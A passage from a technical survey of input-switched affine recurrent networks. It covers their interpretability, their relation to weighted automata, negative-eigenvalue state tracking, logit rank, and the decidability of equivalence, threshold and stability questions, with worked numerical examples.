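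Adding a nonlinear readout to the fixed recurrence improved the score to 2.15 bits, again regardless of the network's size. This improvement was a little over 60 per cent of the improvement from switching. Such a network might do better with a wider readout, since by the universality theorem of Orvieto and colleagues, a wide enough readout can approximate much more complicated functions.

The input-switched network did less well on larger problems. On the Billion Word Benchmark, its best version, with 768 units and 41 million parameters, reached 1.36 bits per character, while an LSTM with 44 million reached 1.1. Foerster and colleagues also recoded Text8 as pairs of characters, which gives 729 possible symbols. With 1.3 million parameters, the input-switched network scored 3.55 bits per pair and the LSTM 3.4. Because the input-switched network needs a separate matrix for each symbol, 1.3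 million parameters allow only about 41 units.

In the abstract of an earlier version, *Intelligible Language Modeling with Input Switched Affine Networks* (2017), Foerster and colleagues claimed "near identical performance" to traditional designs. In the final abstract, they claim only "reasonable performance", which fits the results on the larger problems better. Both comparisons are with the networks of 2017. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) use the network as a theoretical model in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, but describe it as far from the state of the art.

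### One contribution per character

Suppose the network reads three characters. Substituting the update into itself gives

h_3 = W_3 W_2 W_1 h_0 + W_3 W_2 b_1 + W_3 b_2 + b_3

where W_1 and b_1 belong to the first character, and so on. Each character's bias appears in exactly one term. Multiplying by the readout matrix turns these terms into contributions to the scores. For a character that arrived at step s, the contribution to the scores at step t is

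W_ro W_t W_(t-1) … W_(s+1) b_s

The raw scores are exactly the sum of the characters' contributions, the starting-state term and the readout bias b_ro. Each character's contribution depends on that character and the ones after it, but not on those before it. In a nonlinear recurrent network, it would also depend on the state when the character arrived.

Foerster and colleagues analysed "annual revenue" this way. In that phrase, "annual" changes the predicted letter after "reve" from r to n. The state starts at zero, and the contributions of the space and the letters "reve" alone favour r. Because contributions add up, one can sum those of a word's letters to get the contribution of the whole word. In another sentence, "was" and "higher" contribute strongly to the predicted letters of "than".

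A softmax of the readout bias alone gives roughly the frequency of each character in the text. Adding the contribution of the latest character gives roughly how often each character follows that one. Earlier characters also adjust the prediction, by amounts that on average shrink quickly over the first ten or so characters back and more slowly after that. When Foerster and colleagues limited how many past characters the network could use, its predictions improved rapidly as the limit rose to about ten and then levelled off.

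### Contribution and removal

In an input-switched network, a character's contribution to the score is often not the same as the difference the character makes to the score. For example, suppose the network is a single unit that starts at zero and its state is the score. The character "a" halves the state and then adds 4, and "b" reverses the state's sign and then adds 1. The calculation for the string "aba" is as follows.

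| Symbol | State after it | Contribution to the final score |
|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 4 × (−1) × 0.5 = −2 |
| b | −3 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 |
| a | 2.5 | 4 |

b has a positive contribution of 0.5, even though removing it raises the score by 3.5, to 6 for the string "aa". The contribution counts only what b adds to the state, and leaves out that b reverses the sign of what was already there.

Replacing a symbol x at step s by another symbol y changes the scores by

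W_ro P (b_y − b_x) + W_ro P (W_y − W_x) h_(s-1)

where P is the product of the matrices of all later symbols. The first term is the difference between the contributions of the two symbols. The second is the change in how the network carries forward everything before them. Replacing b by a in "aba" adds 1.5 through the first term and 3 through the second, and "aaa" indeed scores 7.

With a fixed transition matrix, W_y equals W_x and the second term disappears, so the effect of replacing a symbol is exactly the difference between the two symbols' contributions. If the replacement is a blank that adds nothing to the state, the effect is exactly the contribution of the removed symbol. Deleting the symbol and closing the gap is a different operation even in a fixed recurrence, because it moves all earlier symbols one step closer to the end.

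In the network for "very good" and "not bad", a word's contribution to the score is unrelated to the effect of removing that word. The network has no biases, so every word contributes zero and the whole score is attributed to the starting state, but removing "not" still reverses the label.

Contributions also depend on an arbitrary choice of zero point for the state. If we subtract 1 from every state in the "aba" example and adjust the weights to match, a halves the state and adds 3.5, and b reverses its sign and subtracts 1. The state starts at −1, and the score is the state plus 1. Every string keeps the same score, but the contribution of b in "aba" changes from 0.5 to −0.5. Foerster and colleagues describe another method, which splits the outputs of LSTMs, as exact but not unique, and this is also true of their own method. The effect of removing or replacing a symbol doesn't depend on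 the zero point, because it depends only on the scores.

These problems do not affect the "annual revenue" example, because the contributions of " reve" do not depend on what came before. If the network reads only " reve" from a zero state, it computes exactly the scores that remain after subtracting the contributions of "annual". In general, when the state starts at zero, deleting the beginning of a text gives the same scores as subtracting its contributions. The same holds for the experiments with a limited history.

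Foerster and colleagues' conclusion that spaces have a disproportionately large importance is more doubtful. They kept only the contributions of the spaces and set those of all letters to zero, and the median loss more than three letters into a word was still below 1 bit per character. But a space's contribution has been multiplied by the matrix of every letter since. Someone who knew only that a word began four letters ago could not predict the next letter nearly so well. Most of the information must therefore come from the letters, even though it is counted as part of the space's contribution.

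### Changing the basis

As with a fixed linear recurrence, one can rewrite the state in new coordinates without changing any score, but here the same invertible matrix must transform every symbol's weights and the readout. One can therefore choose coordinates that make the calculation easier to follow.

An activation function rules this out because it acts on each coordinate separately. ReLU turns the state (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the state by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Changing the coordinates therefore generally changes what a nonlinear network computes.

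Foerster and colleagues used this freedom to divide the 216 dimensions of the Text8 model into a readout subspace of 27 dimensions and a computational subspace of 189. Only the contents of the readout subspace affect the current prediction, but later matrices can move the contents of the computational subspace into it.

They found that in the readout subspace, the biases of vowels resemble one another, as do those of consonants. In the computational subspace, this grouping is absent, but the length of a character's bias is strongly correlated with the logarithm of its frequency. This correlation describes the trained weights more than the function they compute, because a change of basis that stretches some directions and shrinks others can change the lengths without changing any score.

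### The bracket counter

Foerster and colleagues fully explained a smaller network with 35 units. Its inputs are opening and closing round and square brackets, and the letter "a", which serves as noise. The network has to report how deeply each kind of bracket was nested one step earlier, from 0 to 5, so it needs a memory. The output has 12 numbers, six for each kind of bracket, with a single 1 in each six to mark the depth.

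In suitable coordinates, the state consists of 12 readout coordinates and 23 computational ones. Twelve of the computational coordinates hold the current depths in the same code as the output. Each step copies them into the readout coordinates, which produces the required delay, while the matrix for the current symbol updates the depths. For an opening square bracket, this matrix moves the 1 for square brackets one place along and leaves the code for round brackets unchanged.

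| Depth | Code before the bracket | Code after it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 0 0 |
| 2 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 1 0 0 |
| 4 | 0 0 0 0 1 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 1 |
| 5 | 0 0 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 0 0 0 1 |

The last number in the new code is the sum of the last two in the old code, so the depth cannot exceed 5. Each of the other numbers is a copy of its left-hand neighbour in the old code, so the whole update is linear. A closing bracket moves the 1 in the other direction. The network uses 24 of its 35 dimensions, and the other 11 have no noticeable effect.

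This explains the whole mechanism rather than one prediction. The trained weights match the explanation closely but not perfectly, so small errors might build up over long strings. Foerster and colleagues expect the same solution for more kinds of bracket or greater depths. They give no comparable account of the 189 computational dimensions in the text model, where the state does not have to represent anything as simple as a depth.

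### The cost of one matrix per symbol

Switching keeps the computation per step small for the network's size. A network with K symbols and N parameters uses only about N/K of them per step, because it applies only the current symbol's matrix. The Text8 model uses 46,872 of its nearly 1.3 million parameters to update its state at each step.

One can also compute the update for a whole string in advance. Processing "the" one letter at a time has the same effect as a single update with the matrix W_e W_h W_t and the bias W_e W_h b_t + W_e b_h + b_e. A table of these updates for common words would let the network process each word in one step, but for the Text8 model, a table of 10,000 words would have to store about 470 million numbers, roughly 370 times as many as the network itself.

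A large vocabulary causes the same problem without any table. Language models typically use tens of thousands of tokens. With 50,000 tokens and only 216 units, the matrices and biases would take 2.3 billion parameters. Each matrix would also learn only from occurrences of its own token, and many tokens are rare. Foerster and colleagues acknowledge that very large vocabularies may need additional machinery. They also suggest selecting the matrix by pairs or triples of characters, which would keep the number of matrices between those of a character model and a word model.

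### Sharing matrices between symbols

In *Revisiting Bi-Linear State Transitions in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ebrahimi and Memisevic (2025) make the transition matrix a linear function of the input. Each symbol has a vector of D numbers, and its transition matrix is the sum of D shared matrices weighted by those numbers. The update is called bilinear because it is linear in the state and in the input vector separately. If each symbol's vector is all zeros except for a 1 in a position no other symbol uses, each symbol has its own matrix, and the result is an input-switched network without biases. If D is smaller than the number of symbols, the symbols have to share matrices.

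For H hidden units, the shared matrices contain H²D parameters. The experiments use H = D = 256, which gives 16.8 million parameters, compared with 3.3 billion for 50,000 separate matrices. That is still large, and Ebrahimi and Memisevic acknowledge that the number grows roughly with the cube of the number of hidden units. They test two ways to reduce it. A factored version builds every transition matrix from R simple components and needs R(2H + D) parameters. A block-diagonal version splits the state into B groups that do not interact, which divides the number of parameters by B.

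These models were trained on sequences of 2 to 10 items and tested on sequences of 500. The table gives results for tasks with 25 possible values, scaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1. The random machine has 25 states and 25 input symbols, and each state maps the inputs to next states by a random permutation.

| Model | Addition modulo 25 | Random machine | Arithmetic modulo 25 |
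|---|---|---|---|
| Full bilinear | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Blocks of 64 units | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Factored | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| LSTM | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.99 |

Networks that share matrices can therefore still track state exactly over long sequences, but the versions that need less computation fail on the hardest task. The version that needs the least, with blocks of one unit, learned only addition modulo 2, which is parity.

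These models have no biases or other additive terms, so multiplying the state by a constant changes only its scale. One can therefore rescale the state during a long run to keep it from growing or vanishing. Additive terms made no difference to the full bilinear model, but a version whose matrices only rotate pairs of units failed at addition when they were included. Leaving them out also makes the method of contributions useless, because it attributes the whole output to the starting state, as in the "very good" example. One can still calculate the exact effect of replacing a symbol.

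*On the Expressiveness and Length Generalization of Selective State-Space Models* (Terzić, Hersche and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with a dictionary of 5 to 20 dense matrices. For each input, a softmax assigns weights to these matrices, and the transition matrix is their weighted average, rescaled to keep the state stable. For k matrices, n units and input vectors of d numbers, this takes k(d + n²) parameters. With k = 20 and n = d = 64, that is 83,200, regardless of how many tokens there are. Since the weights depend only on the current token, one can calculate each token's matrix in advance and run the recurrence as an input-switched affine network.

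One-layer models trained on strings of up to 40 symbols were tested on strings of up to 500. The best of three runs reached at least 99.9 per cent accuracy on all seven tasks, including the composition of even permutations of five objects. The three-run average was lower on two tasks, at 98.5 and 93.3 per cent.

The readout consists of layer normalisation followed by a linear map. When Terzić and colleagues replaced the linear map with a small ReLU network, the best accuracy on arithmetic fell from 99.9 to 71.9 per cent. A more powerful readout can represent everything the linear one can, so the drop in accuracy must come from training.

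### Routed banks of transitions

A network can also store many matrices and use only a few at a time. *Yggdrasil* (Santoni, 2026) stacks several recurrent layers, the first of which is an input-switched affine recurrence. Each later layer stores 2^D transitions, with their own input and output weights, and selects one with a decision tree. The tree makes D comparisons, using the current token and the state of the layer below, so doubling the number of stored transitions adds only one comparison per layer.

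Each layer is affine in its own state because no layer uses its own past state to select a transition. The stack as a whole is not affine, because an early token can change one layer's state and so change which transitions the next layer selects. Within a layer, contributions add up exactly for a fixed series of transitions, but replacing a token can change that series.

Santoni proves that a single layer whose linear map depends only on the current token cannot remember the first symbol of a binary string if its matrices never lengthen a vector and its state takes only finitely many values. The same symbol would have to set the memory at the first step and leave it unchanged at every later step. Two layers can remember it, because the first layer's output can mark which symbol is first.

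Both conditions matter. In exact arithmetic, a single unit can store the first symbol of an input of any length by doubling its state at each step, then adding 1 for the symbol 1 or subtracting 1 for the symbol 0. The state stays positive if the first symbol was 1 and negative if it was 0. But the state can grow to nearly 2^t after t steps, which overflows a 32-bit float after about 128 steps.

The bank lets a large model run quickly on an ordinary processor. Santoni's largest text model reads about 330,000 parameters per step, less than 0.22 per cent of those it stores. It scored 1.540 bits per byte on enwik8, which is Wikipedia text with its markup, so the score can't be compared with those for Text8. The best other model that read a similar number of parameters per step scored 1.673. However, Santoni's model occupies 681 megabytes, while ordinary dense models with the same number of active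 parameters need about 1.5 megabytes. Santoni notes that a transformer with 41 million parameters, which takes comparable storage, scores 1.06, although it reads all its parameters at every step.

Switching the transitions accounted for only a minor part of the benefit on text. When each routed layer used one shared transition matrix but still selected its other weights, the score changed by at most 0.003 bits per byte. However, the model with shared transitions failed at arithmetic modulo 5, which requires resetting parts of its memory under certain conditions. In the 2017 experiments, by contrast, switching the transition accounted for the entire difference between 3.1 and 1.58 bits, because those networks had no other way to make characters interact.

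### A model of language models

Golowich and colleagues use the network to describe other language models mathematically. A model's logit rank is the rank of a table with one row for every possible beginning of a text (a history) and one column for every possible continuation followed by a next token. Each entry is the model's score for that token after that history and continuation, relative to the average score of all tokens.

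An input-switched affine network with a small state has a low logit rank. An extra unit that always equals 1 can replace the biases, so we can assume there are none. After any history, the state is a list of d numbers. Processing a continuation multiplies this list by the continuation's matrices, and the readout maps the result linearly to scores. Every entry in the table is therefore a weighted sum of d numbers that depend only on the history, with weights that depend only on the continuation and the next token, so the table has rank at most d.

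Golowich and colleagues prove that the converse also holds if the matrices may change from one time step to the next. A language model for texts of a fixed length can be written as such a time-varying network with d hidden dimensions if and only if the corresponding table for each history length has rank at most d. The theorem holds regardless of how the model works inside, so it applies to transformers too.

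Real language models meet this condition only approximately. Golowich and colleagues calculated parts of the table, with up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 continuations, for several open models. The singular values, which measure how much each additional dimension adds, fell approximately as a power of their position in the list. For most models the exponent was slightly above 1/2. If that holds for the full table, then for any given average error, a fixed rank is enough however large the table is. An untrained model had an exponent of about 0.37, which is too low for a fixed rank to be enough.

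An input-switched network is still not a practical replacement for a transformer, because with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 500 dimensions, its matrices would take 25 billion parameters for each time step. The result's value is theoretical. For example, Golowich and colleagues show that an algorithm can learn a close approximation of any such network in polynomial time if it can query the network's scores after any text. Learning from sample texts alone is believed to be infeasible in the worst case, because these networks can generate parity with random errors. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) extends the learning result to models whose logit rank is only approximately low.

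## Weighted automata and what can be decided about input-switched networks

Without its softmax, an input-switched affine network is a weighted automaton, a kind of machine that computer scientists have studied since the early 1960s, so theorems about weighted automata apply to it. A fast algorithm can test whether two such networks compute the same function, but no algorithm can determine in general whether any string scores above a threshold or whether the state stays bounded.

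### One matrix per symbol

A weighted automaton consists of a start vector, a square matrix for each symbol and an end vector. The score of a string is the start vector multiplied by the matrix of each symbol in turn, and then by the end vector. In a network, the start vector is the initial state and the end vector is the readout.

Rabusseau, Li and Precup (2019), in *Connecting Weighted Automata and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning*, relate weighted automata to second-order recurrent networks. Without activation functions, these networks are the same as the bilinear networks of Ebrahimi and Memisevic, so they have one transition matrix per symbol when the symbols are one-hot encoded. Weighted automata with n states therefore compute the same functions of strings as linear second-order networks with n units, using the same matrices.

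An input-switched affine network also adds a bias for each symbol. If the state has an extra coordinate that always equals 1, each symbol's matrix can include its bias. In the earlier example, "a" halved the state h and added 4, while "b" reversed the sign of h and added 1. With the state written as (h, 1), each of these updates is multiplication by a single matrix.

| Symbol | Rows of the matrix | New h |
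|---|---|---|
| a | (0.5, 4) and (0, 1) | 0.5h + 4 |
| b | (−1, 1) and (0, 1) | −h + 1 |

Starting from (0, 1), the string "aba" leads to (4, 1), then (−3, 1), then (2.5, 1), as before. The same construction turns the Text8 model, which has 216 units, into an automaton with 217 states and 27 end vectors, one for each score.

A function's Hankel matrix is an infinite table with a row for every beginning of a string and a column for every ending. Each entry is the function's value on the two joined together. Kiefer's *Notes on Equivalence and Minimization of Weighted Automata* (2020) proves the classical theorem that the smallest automaton computing the function has as many states as the rank of this table. For example, suppose a function is 1 for strings with equally many a's and b's and 0 for all others. In the rows a, aa, aaa and so on and the columns b, bb, bbb and so on, its table has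 ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The rank is therefore infinite, so no finite network computes this function exactly.

With a threshold, however, three units are enough to recognise these strings. If d is the number of a's minus the number of b's, the state can hold d², d and 1. Reading "a" changes d² to d² + 2d + 1 and reading "b" changes it to d² − 2d + 1, both of which are weighted sums of the old state's entries. The score 1 − d² is above 0.5 exactly when the two counts are equal. No finite-state machine can recognise these strings, because d can be arbitrarily large.

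### Finite automata as switched matrices

A single unit can compute parity if its value starts at 1, changes sign when it reads a 1 and stays the same when it reads a 0. The strings 00 and 11 then score 1, while 01 and 10 score −1. A fixed linear recurrence cannot produce these scores because its scores for 00 and 11 must add up to the same total as its scores for 01 and 10.

A network can also simulate any finite automaton, using one unit per state. For example, three units are enough to detect whether a string contains "ab".

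| Current state | Meaning | After "a" | After "b" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No "ab" yet, last letter not "a" | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | No "ab" yet, last letter "a" | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | "ab" has occurred | 3 | 3 |

The unit for the current state is 1 and the others are 0. The matrix for "a" has the rows (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the matrix for "b" has the rows (1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1). On the string "bab", the state starts at (1, 0, 0) and becomes (1, 0, 0), then (0, 1, 0), then (0, 0, 1), and the third unit gives the answer. The state always contains a single 1, so its values never grow or need rounding, however long the string is.

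An input-switched network can simulate some automata with far fewer units than the automata have states. An automaton that tracks the order of five objects needs 120 states, one for each possible order. A network can track the order with five units holding the labels 1 to 5 if each symbol's matrix permutes the units. S4 and Mamba cannot track the order for inputs of every length unless TC0 equals NC1.

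### What cheaper matrices lose

Multiplying a state of n units by a full matrix takes n² multiplications, so large models use matrices that need fewer. Mamba uses diagonal matrices, and DeltaNet, another linear recurrent model, uses matrices of the form I − βkkᵀ, where the unit vector k and the number β depend on the input. Such a matrix multiplies the part of the state that points along k by 1 − β and leaves the rest unchanged. In the original DeltaNet, β lies between 0 and 1, so no eigenvalue is negative.

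Sarrof and colleagues proved that diagonal models with non-negative factors cannot compute parity at every length with finite precision. Grazzi and colleagues extend this result to models whose transition matrices need not be diagonal, including DeltaNet. Such a model can compute parity at every length with finite precision only if at least one layer has a transition matrix with an eigenvalue that is negative or not real. Otherwise, as in the diagonal case, the output eventually stops changing on a string of ones, while the parity flips with each additional one.

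Counting modulo 3 requires more than negative eigenvalues, even when every input is a 1. A negative eigenvalue can make the state alternate between two values, and further layers can turn this into cycles of length four, eight and so on, but not three. Grazzi and colleagues prove that, for any modulus that is not a power of two, some product of a layer's transition matrices must have an eigenvalue that is not real. Real triangular matrices cannot meet this condition, because their products are also triangular and have real eigenvalues. A rotation by 120 degrees meets it, and returns a two-unit state to its starting point after three steps.

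Grazzi and colleagues therefore extend the eigenvalue range from [0, 1] to [−1, 1]. They replace each Mamba factor s by 2s − 1 and double β in DeltaNet. Neither change adds noticeable computation. When the doubled β equals 2, DeltaNet's matrix is a reflection. For example, k = (0.707, −0.707) gives a matrix that swaps two units. Two reflections in lines 60 degrees apart make a rotation by 120 degrees, and a second layer can alternate between the two reflections to count modulo 3.

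To test the change, they trained models on sequences of 3 to 40 symbols and evaluated them on sequences of 40 to 256. Each score below is the best of three runs, scaled so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect result gives 1.

| Model | Eigenvalue range | Parity | Modular arithmetic without brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | [0, 1] | 0.000 | 0.095 |
| Mamba | [−1, 1] | 1.000 | 0.241 |
| DeltaNet | [0, 1] | 0.017 | 0.314 |
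| DeltaNet | [−1, 1] | 1.000 | 0.971 |

The results agree with the theory. Both models learn parity when their matrices can have negative eigenvalues, but only DeltaNet, whose matrices are not diagonal, comes close to solving modular arithmetic.

Another limitation of diagonal matrices, even with complex entries, is that they commute, meaning that the order in which they act makes no difference. Ebrahimi and Memisevic point out that a recurrence that only multiplies its state by such matrices can represent addition modulo any number, but not operations whose order matters. For example, swapping the first two of three cups and then the last two gives a different result from doing the same swaps in the opposite order.

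Products of several DeltaNet matrices avoid this problem. Grazzi and colleagues prove that stacks of layers with such products can recognise every regular language. However, their construction needs up to 2^n layers for an automaton with n states, whereas one layer is enough with unrestricted 0-1 matrices. Unlike those matrices, the DeltaNet products never increase the norm of the state vector.

Siems, Grazzi and colleagues found evidence that a trained model uses its negative eigenvalues (*Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, 2026). They trained a DeltaNet with 280 million parameters on records of Python sessions that shuffle variables and occasionally print one. Each layer has several heads, which are recurrences that run side by side. One head in layer 12 consistently set its doubled β to 2, which gives an eigenvalue of −1. Restricting that head to non-negative eigenvalues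 made the model much less accurate, while restricting any other head made no difference.

### Beliefs that fade away

In those Python sessions, the input specifies every swap. Real programs also contain steps with unknown results, such as a swap that depends on a random number. A model can then at best track a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. Siems and colleagues argue that linear recurrences have trouble tracking beliefs.

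Suppose a job is either finished or waiting in one of two queues. At each step, a waiting job finishes with probability 1/2. After each step, a message reports that the job has not finished, without naming the queue. If both queues were equally likely at the start, the correct belief after every message is (0, 1/2, 1/2), where the first entry is the probability that the job has finished. Computing this belief requires setting the first entry to zero and dividing the other two by their sum. The division is nonlinear, so a linear recurrence must leave it to the readout. Without it, the nonzero entries of the recurrent state halve with each message, from (0, 1/2, 1/2) to (0, 1/4, 1/4) and then (0, 1/8, 1/8). After about 150 messages, they round to zero in 32-bit floating point.

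Doubling the state at each message would fix this example. But if many messages arrived with no step between them, the state would keep doubling until it overflowed.

Siems and colleagues also analyse a smaller representation for shuffled lists, which stores the probability that each position holds each element. When a message reveals an element's position, an additive term can reset that entry to 1. But if one element is revealed repeatedly while another is only ever inferred, the other's entries still halve each time. Messages that reveal the whole state prevent this by resetting everything.

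The paper presents these constructed sequences as strong evidence of a difficulty, not a general proof. With finite precision there are finitely many beliefs, so in principle a network could have one unit for each. For a list of ten elements with ten levels per probability, that would require about 10^81 units.

The problem comes from the limited range of stored numbers, not from what a weighted automaton can represent. In the job example, the ratios between the entries are always correct. A program that runs the recurrence step by step can rescale the whole state whenever it gets too small, as Ebrahimi and Memisevic do with their networks. Siems and colleagues note that similar rescaling is standard in other probabilistic models, but they count it as a nonlinear step in the recurrence.

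### Testing whether two networks are equivalent

To test whether two weighted automata compute the same function, one first combines their states into a single list and defines a new score, the first automaton's score minus the second's. The automata are equivalent if this difference is zero for every string. Kiefer describes the following algorithm:

- Keep the empty string and the state it leads to, which is the starting state.
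- Extend each kept string by each symbol. Keep the longer string only if its state is not a weighted sum of the states already kept.
- Stop when no extension adds a new string. The automata are equivalent exactly when the difference is zero for every kept string.

Suppose the first network has units x and y, which start at (1, 0). The symbol 1 swaps them, the symbol 0 leaves them unchanged, and the score is y. The second network has units s and c, which start at (1, 1). The symbol 1 changes the sign of s, the symbol 0 leaves s unchanged, and neither symbol changes c. Its score is (c − s)/2. The difference between the two scores is y − (c − s)/2.

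| String | (x, y, s, c) | Difference | Keep? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | (1, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | Yes |
| 0 | (1, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | No |
| 1 | (0, 1, −1, 1) | 0 | Yes |
| 10 | (0, 1, −1, 1) | 0 | No |
| 11 | (1, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | No |

The algorithm keeps two strings and then stops, which proves that the networks agree on all strings; both compute parity. The proof works because every reachable state is a weighted sum of the kept states, so the difference between the networks' outputs is always a weighted sum of zeros.

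Now suppose a small flaw in the second network makes the symbol 0 change s to 0.9s + 0.1c. This has no effect when s is 1, so the strings "0" and "1" still score correctly. After "10", however, s is −0.8 and the difference is 0.1, so the algorithm reports "10" as a counterexample.

For automata with n and m states, the algorithm keeps at most n + m strings, so if the automata differ, they differ on some string of at most n + m − 1 symbols. The number of arithmetic operations is proportional to the alphabet size times (n + m)³. For two networks the size of the Text8 model, that product is about 2.2 billion, which a computer can handle in seconds using floating-point numbers. A strict proof needs exact fractions, which take longer. Kiefer traces the method to Marcel-Paul Schützenberger's 1961 work and credits Wen-Guey Tzeng with the first explicit polynomial-time algorithm, in 1992. *On the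 Complexity of Equivalence and Minimisation for Q-weighted Automata* (Kiefer, Murawski and colleagues, 2013) gives a randomised version that suits parallel computers.

The test can also verify some properties of a single network. For example, to check that a network always treats "A" and "a" alike, one can make a copy that uses the weights for "a" for both letters, then test whether the copy is equivalent to the original. A related algorithm finds the smallest automaton that computes the same function as a given network. Any two smallest automata for a function differ only by a change of basis.

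### Does any string score above a threshold?

Two separately trained networks will hardly ever be exactly equivalent, so it is more useful to ask whether their scores ever differ by more than, say, 0.01. This means asking whether an automaton that combines the two networks ever scores above a threshold, and no algorithm can answer that for all weighted automata.

We can show this with Post's correspondence problem, a puzzle with several kinds of tile, each with one word on the top and another on the bottom. The task is to lay one or more tiles in a row, repeating them if necessary, so that the top and the bottom spell the same word. No algorithm can determine for every such puzzle whether it has a solution, even with only five kinds of tile.

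Suppose tile A has 12 on top and 1 below, and tile B has 1 on top and 21 below. A network can read a row of tiles as a string and store the digits along the top as a number x and the digits along the bottom as a number y. Reading A changes x to 100x + 12 and y to 10y + 1. Reading B changes x to 10x + 1 and y to 100y + 21.

| String | x | y | 1 − (x − y)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 1 | −120 |
| BA | 112 | 211 | −9,800 |
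| AB | 121 | 121 | 1 |

The last column is above 0.5 only if the words match. To compute it, the network stores x², xy, y², x, y and 1. Each tile replaces these values with weighted sums of them. For example, tile A replaces x² with 10,000x² + 2,400x + 144. A seventh unit rules out the empty string by subtracting 1 from the score until the first tile arrives. Some string then scores above 0.5 exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so an algorithm for the threshold question would solve every puzzle. Alsmann and Lange needed ReLU layers for their undecidability proof, but this network has no nonlinear functions.

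If the string can have at most n symbols, the question becomes decidable but is NP-complete (with n in unary), as is the puzzle with at most n tiles. The same question is easy for a fixed linear recurrence.

The numbers in this network grow quickly, but bounding them does not help. A probabilistic automaton is a weighted automaton whose state is a list of probabilities, so every number stays between 0 and 1. Rote (2024), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable*, reviews the proofs that the threshold question is undecidable for these automata, for any threshold strictly between 0 and 1. Most papers credit the result to a 1971 book by Azaria Paz, but Rote traces the first proof to Masakazu Nasu and Namio Honda in 1969. Blondel and Canterini (2003), in *Undecidable problems for probabilistic automata of fixed dimension*, showed that several such problems remain undecidable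 when the numbers of symbols and states are fixed. Rote gives these sizes for which the threshold question is undecidable:

| Symbols | States | What the algorithm receives |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 | The matrices |
| 2 | 20 | The matrices |
| 53 | 11 | Only the starting probabilities |

In the last case, the matrices are fixed in advance. Even an algorithm designed for this one automaton cannot determine, for every starting state, whether some string scores above 1/4.

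A wide margin does not make the question decidable either. Rote describes automata for which either some string scores above 0.99 or every string scores below 0.01, and no algorithm can always determine which. For a stable fixed recurrence, by contrast, a margin was enough to limit the search to finitely many steps. Limiting precision does make the question decidable, as it does for state space models.

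### Two stable matrices that are unstable together

If a recurrence has one fixed transition matrix, its eigenvalues determine whether its state dies out. With two matrices, checking the eigenvalues of each is not enough. Suppose a network has units p and q. The symbol "a" sets p to 2q and q to 0, and the symbol "b" sets q to 2p and p to 0. Both transition matrices have a spectral radius of 0, so repeating either symbol erases the state within two steps. But alternating the symbols can double the state at every step.

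| Input | States after (0, 1) |
|---|---|
| a, a, a, a | (2, 0), (0, 0), (0, 0), (0, 0) |
| b, b, b, b | (0, 0), (0, 0), (0, 0), (0, 0) |
| a, b, a, b | (2, 0), (0, 4), (8, 0), (0, 16) |

The joint spectral radius measures the fastest growth any input sequence can produce. It is the limit, as m grows, of the m-th root of the largest norm among all products of m matrices. For a single matrix it equals the ordinary spectral radius, and for the pair above it equals 2. If the joint spectral radius is below 1, the influence of the starting state dies out under every input sequence. If it is above 1, some sequence makes the state grow without limit.

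In *The boundedness of all products of a pair of matrices is undecidable*, Blondel and Tsitsiklis (2000) proved that no algorithm can determine, for every pair of rational matrices, whether all their products stay bounded. Nor can any algorithm determine, for every pair, whether the joint spectral radius is at most 1. According to Rote, the proof relies on the threshold problem for probabilistic automata. A verifier can therefore use a routine eigenvalue calculation for one matrix but has no general algorithm for two.

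Testing repeating patterns of inputs is not enough to establish stability either. Blondel, Theys and Vladimirov prove in *Switched systems that are periodically stable may be unstable* that, for some pair of 2 by 2 matrices, every repeating pattern shrinks the state to zero but some non-repeating sequence does not.

Many individual cases can still be decided. A verifier can compute all matrix products of length one, then length two, and so on. If every product of some length has a norm below 1, the network is stable. If some product has a spectral radius above 1, repeating the corresponding inputs makes the state grow. For example, suppose "b" in the pair above sets q to 0.4p instead of 2p. The matrix for "a" still has a row-sum norm of 2, but the products "aa" and "bb" are zero, and the other two products of length two have norm 0.8. No input sequence can therefore make the state grow indefinitely.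 The search can take a lot of computation, because a network with 27 symbols has about 14 million products of length five.

As with a fixed recurrence, stability lets a verifier answer the threshold question by testing only strings up to some length, unless the highest possible score is too close to the threshold.

The search for a proof of stability never ends if the joint spectral radius is exactly 1. *A note on the Joint Spectral Radius* (2015) states that it was then unknown whether another algorithm could always determine if the radius is below 1. The radius can be approximated as closely as desired, according to *It is undecidable whether the growth rate of a given bilinear system is 1* (2022), but no approximation can distinguish exactly 1 from a number extremely close to it.

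A network that remembers something forever cannot have a joint spectral radius below 1. The parity unit, which multiplies its state by 1 or −1, has a radius of exactly 1. Designers can still keep the state bounded by choosing matrices none of which increases a chosen norm of the state. The matrices of a finite automaton never increase the sum of the state's absolute values, and DeltaNet's matrices never increase the state's length. Thapliyal's requirement that the row-sum norm be below 1 is unnecessarily strict for a fixed recurrence, but it is useful here because it guarantees stability if every matrix meets it. Bounding the state is not enough to make the threshold question decidable, because the question is undecidable for probabilistic automata, whose states are always bounded.

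## What the restrictions cost on measured tasks

A theorem can show that a restricted network cannot compute some function, but not how much the restriction lowers accuracy on a practical task, which may not require that function. Measuring this effect requires an experiment that changes one restriction and keeps the network's size, data and training the same. The Text8 comparison of fixed and switched matrices was close to this, but few experiments are as well controlled.

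### Choosing how many units are nonlinear

Brenner and Koppe (2026), in *Uncovering the Computational Roles of Nonlinearity in Sequence Modeling Using Almost-Linear RNNs*, vary the amount of nonlinearity in a recurrence one unit at a time. Their network has M units, and P of them pass through a ReLU. The update is

z_t = A z_(t-1) + W Φ(z_(t-1)) + C s_t + h

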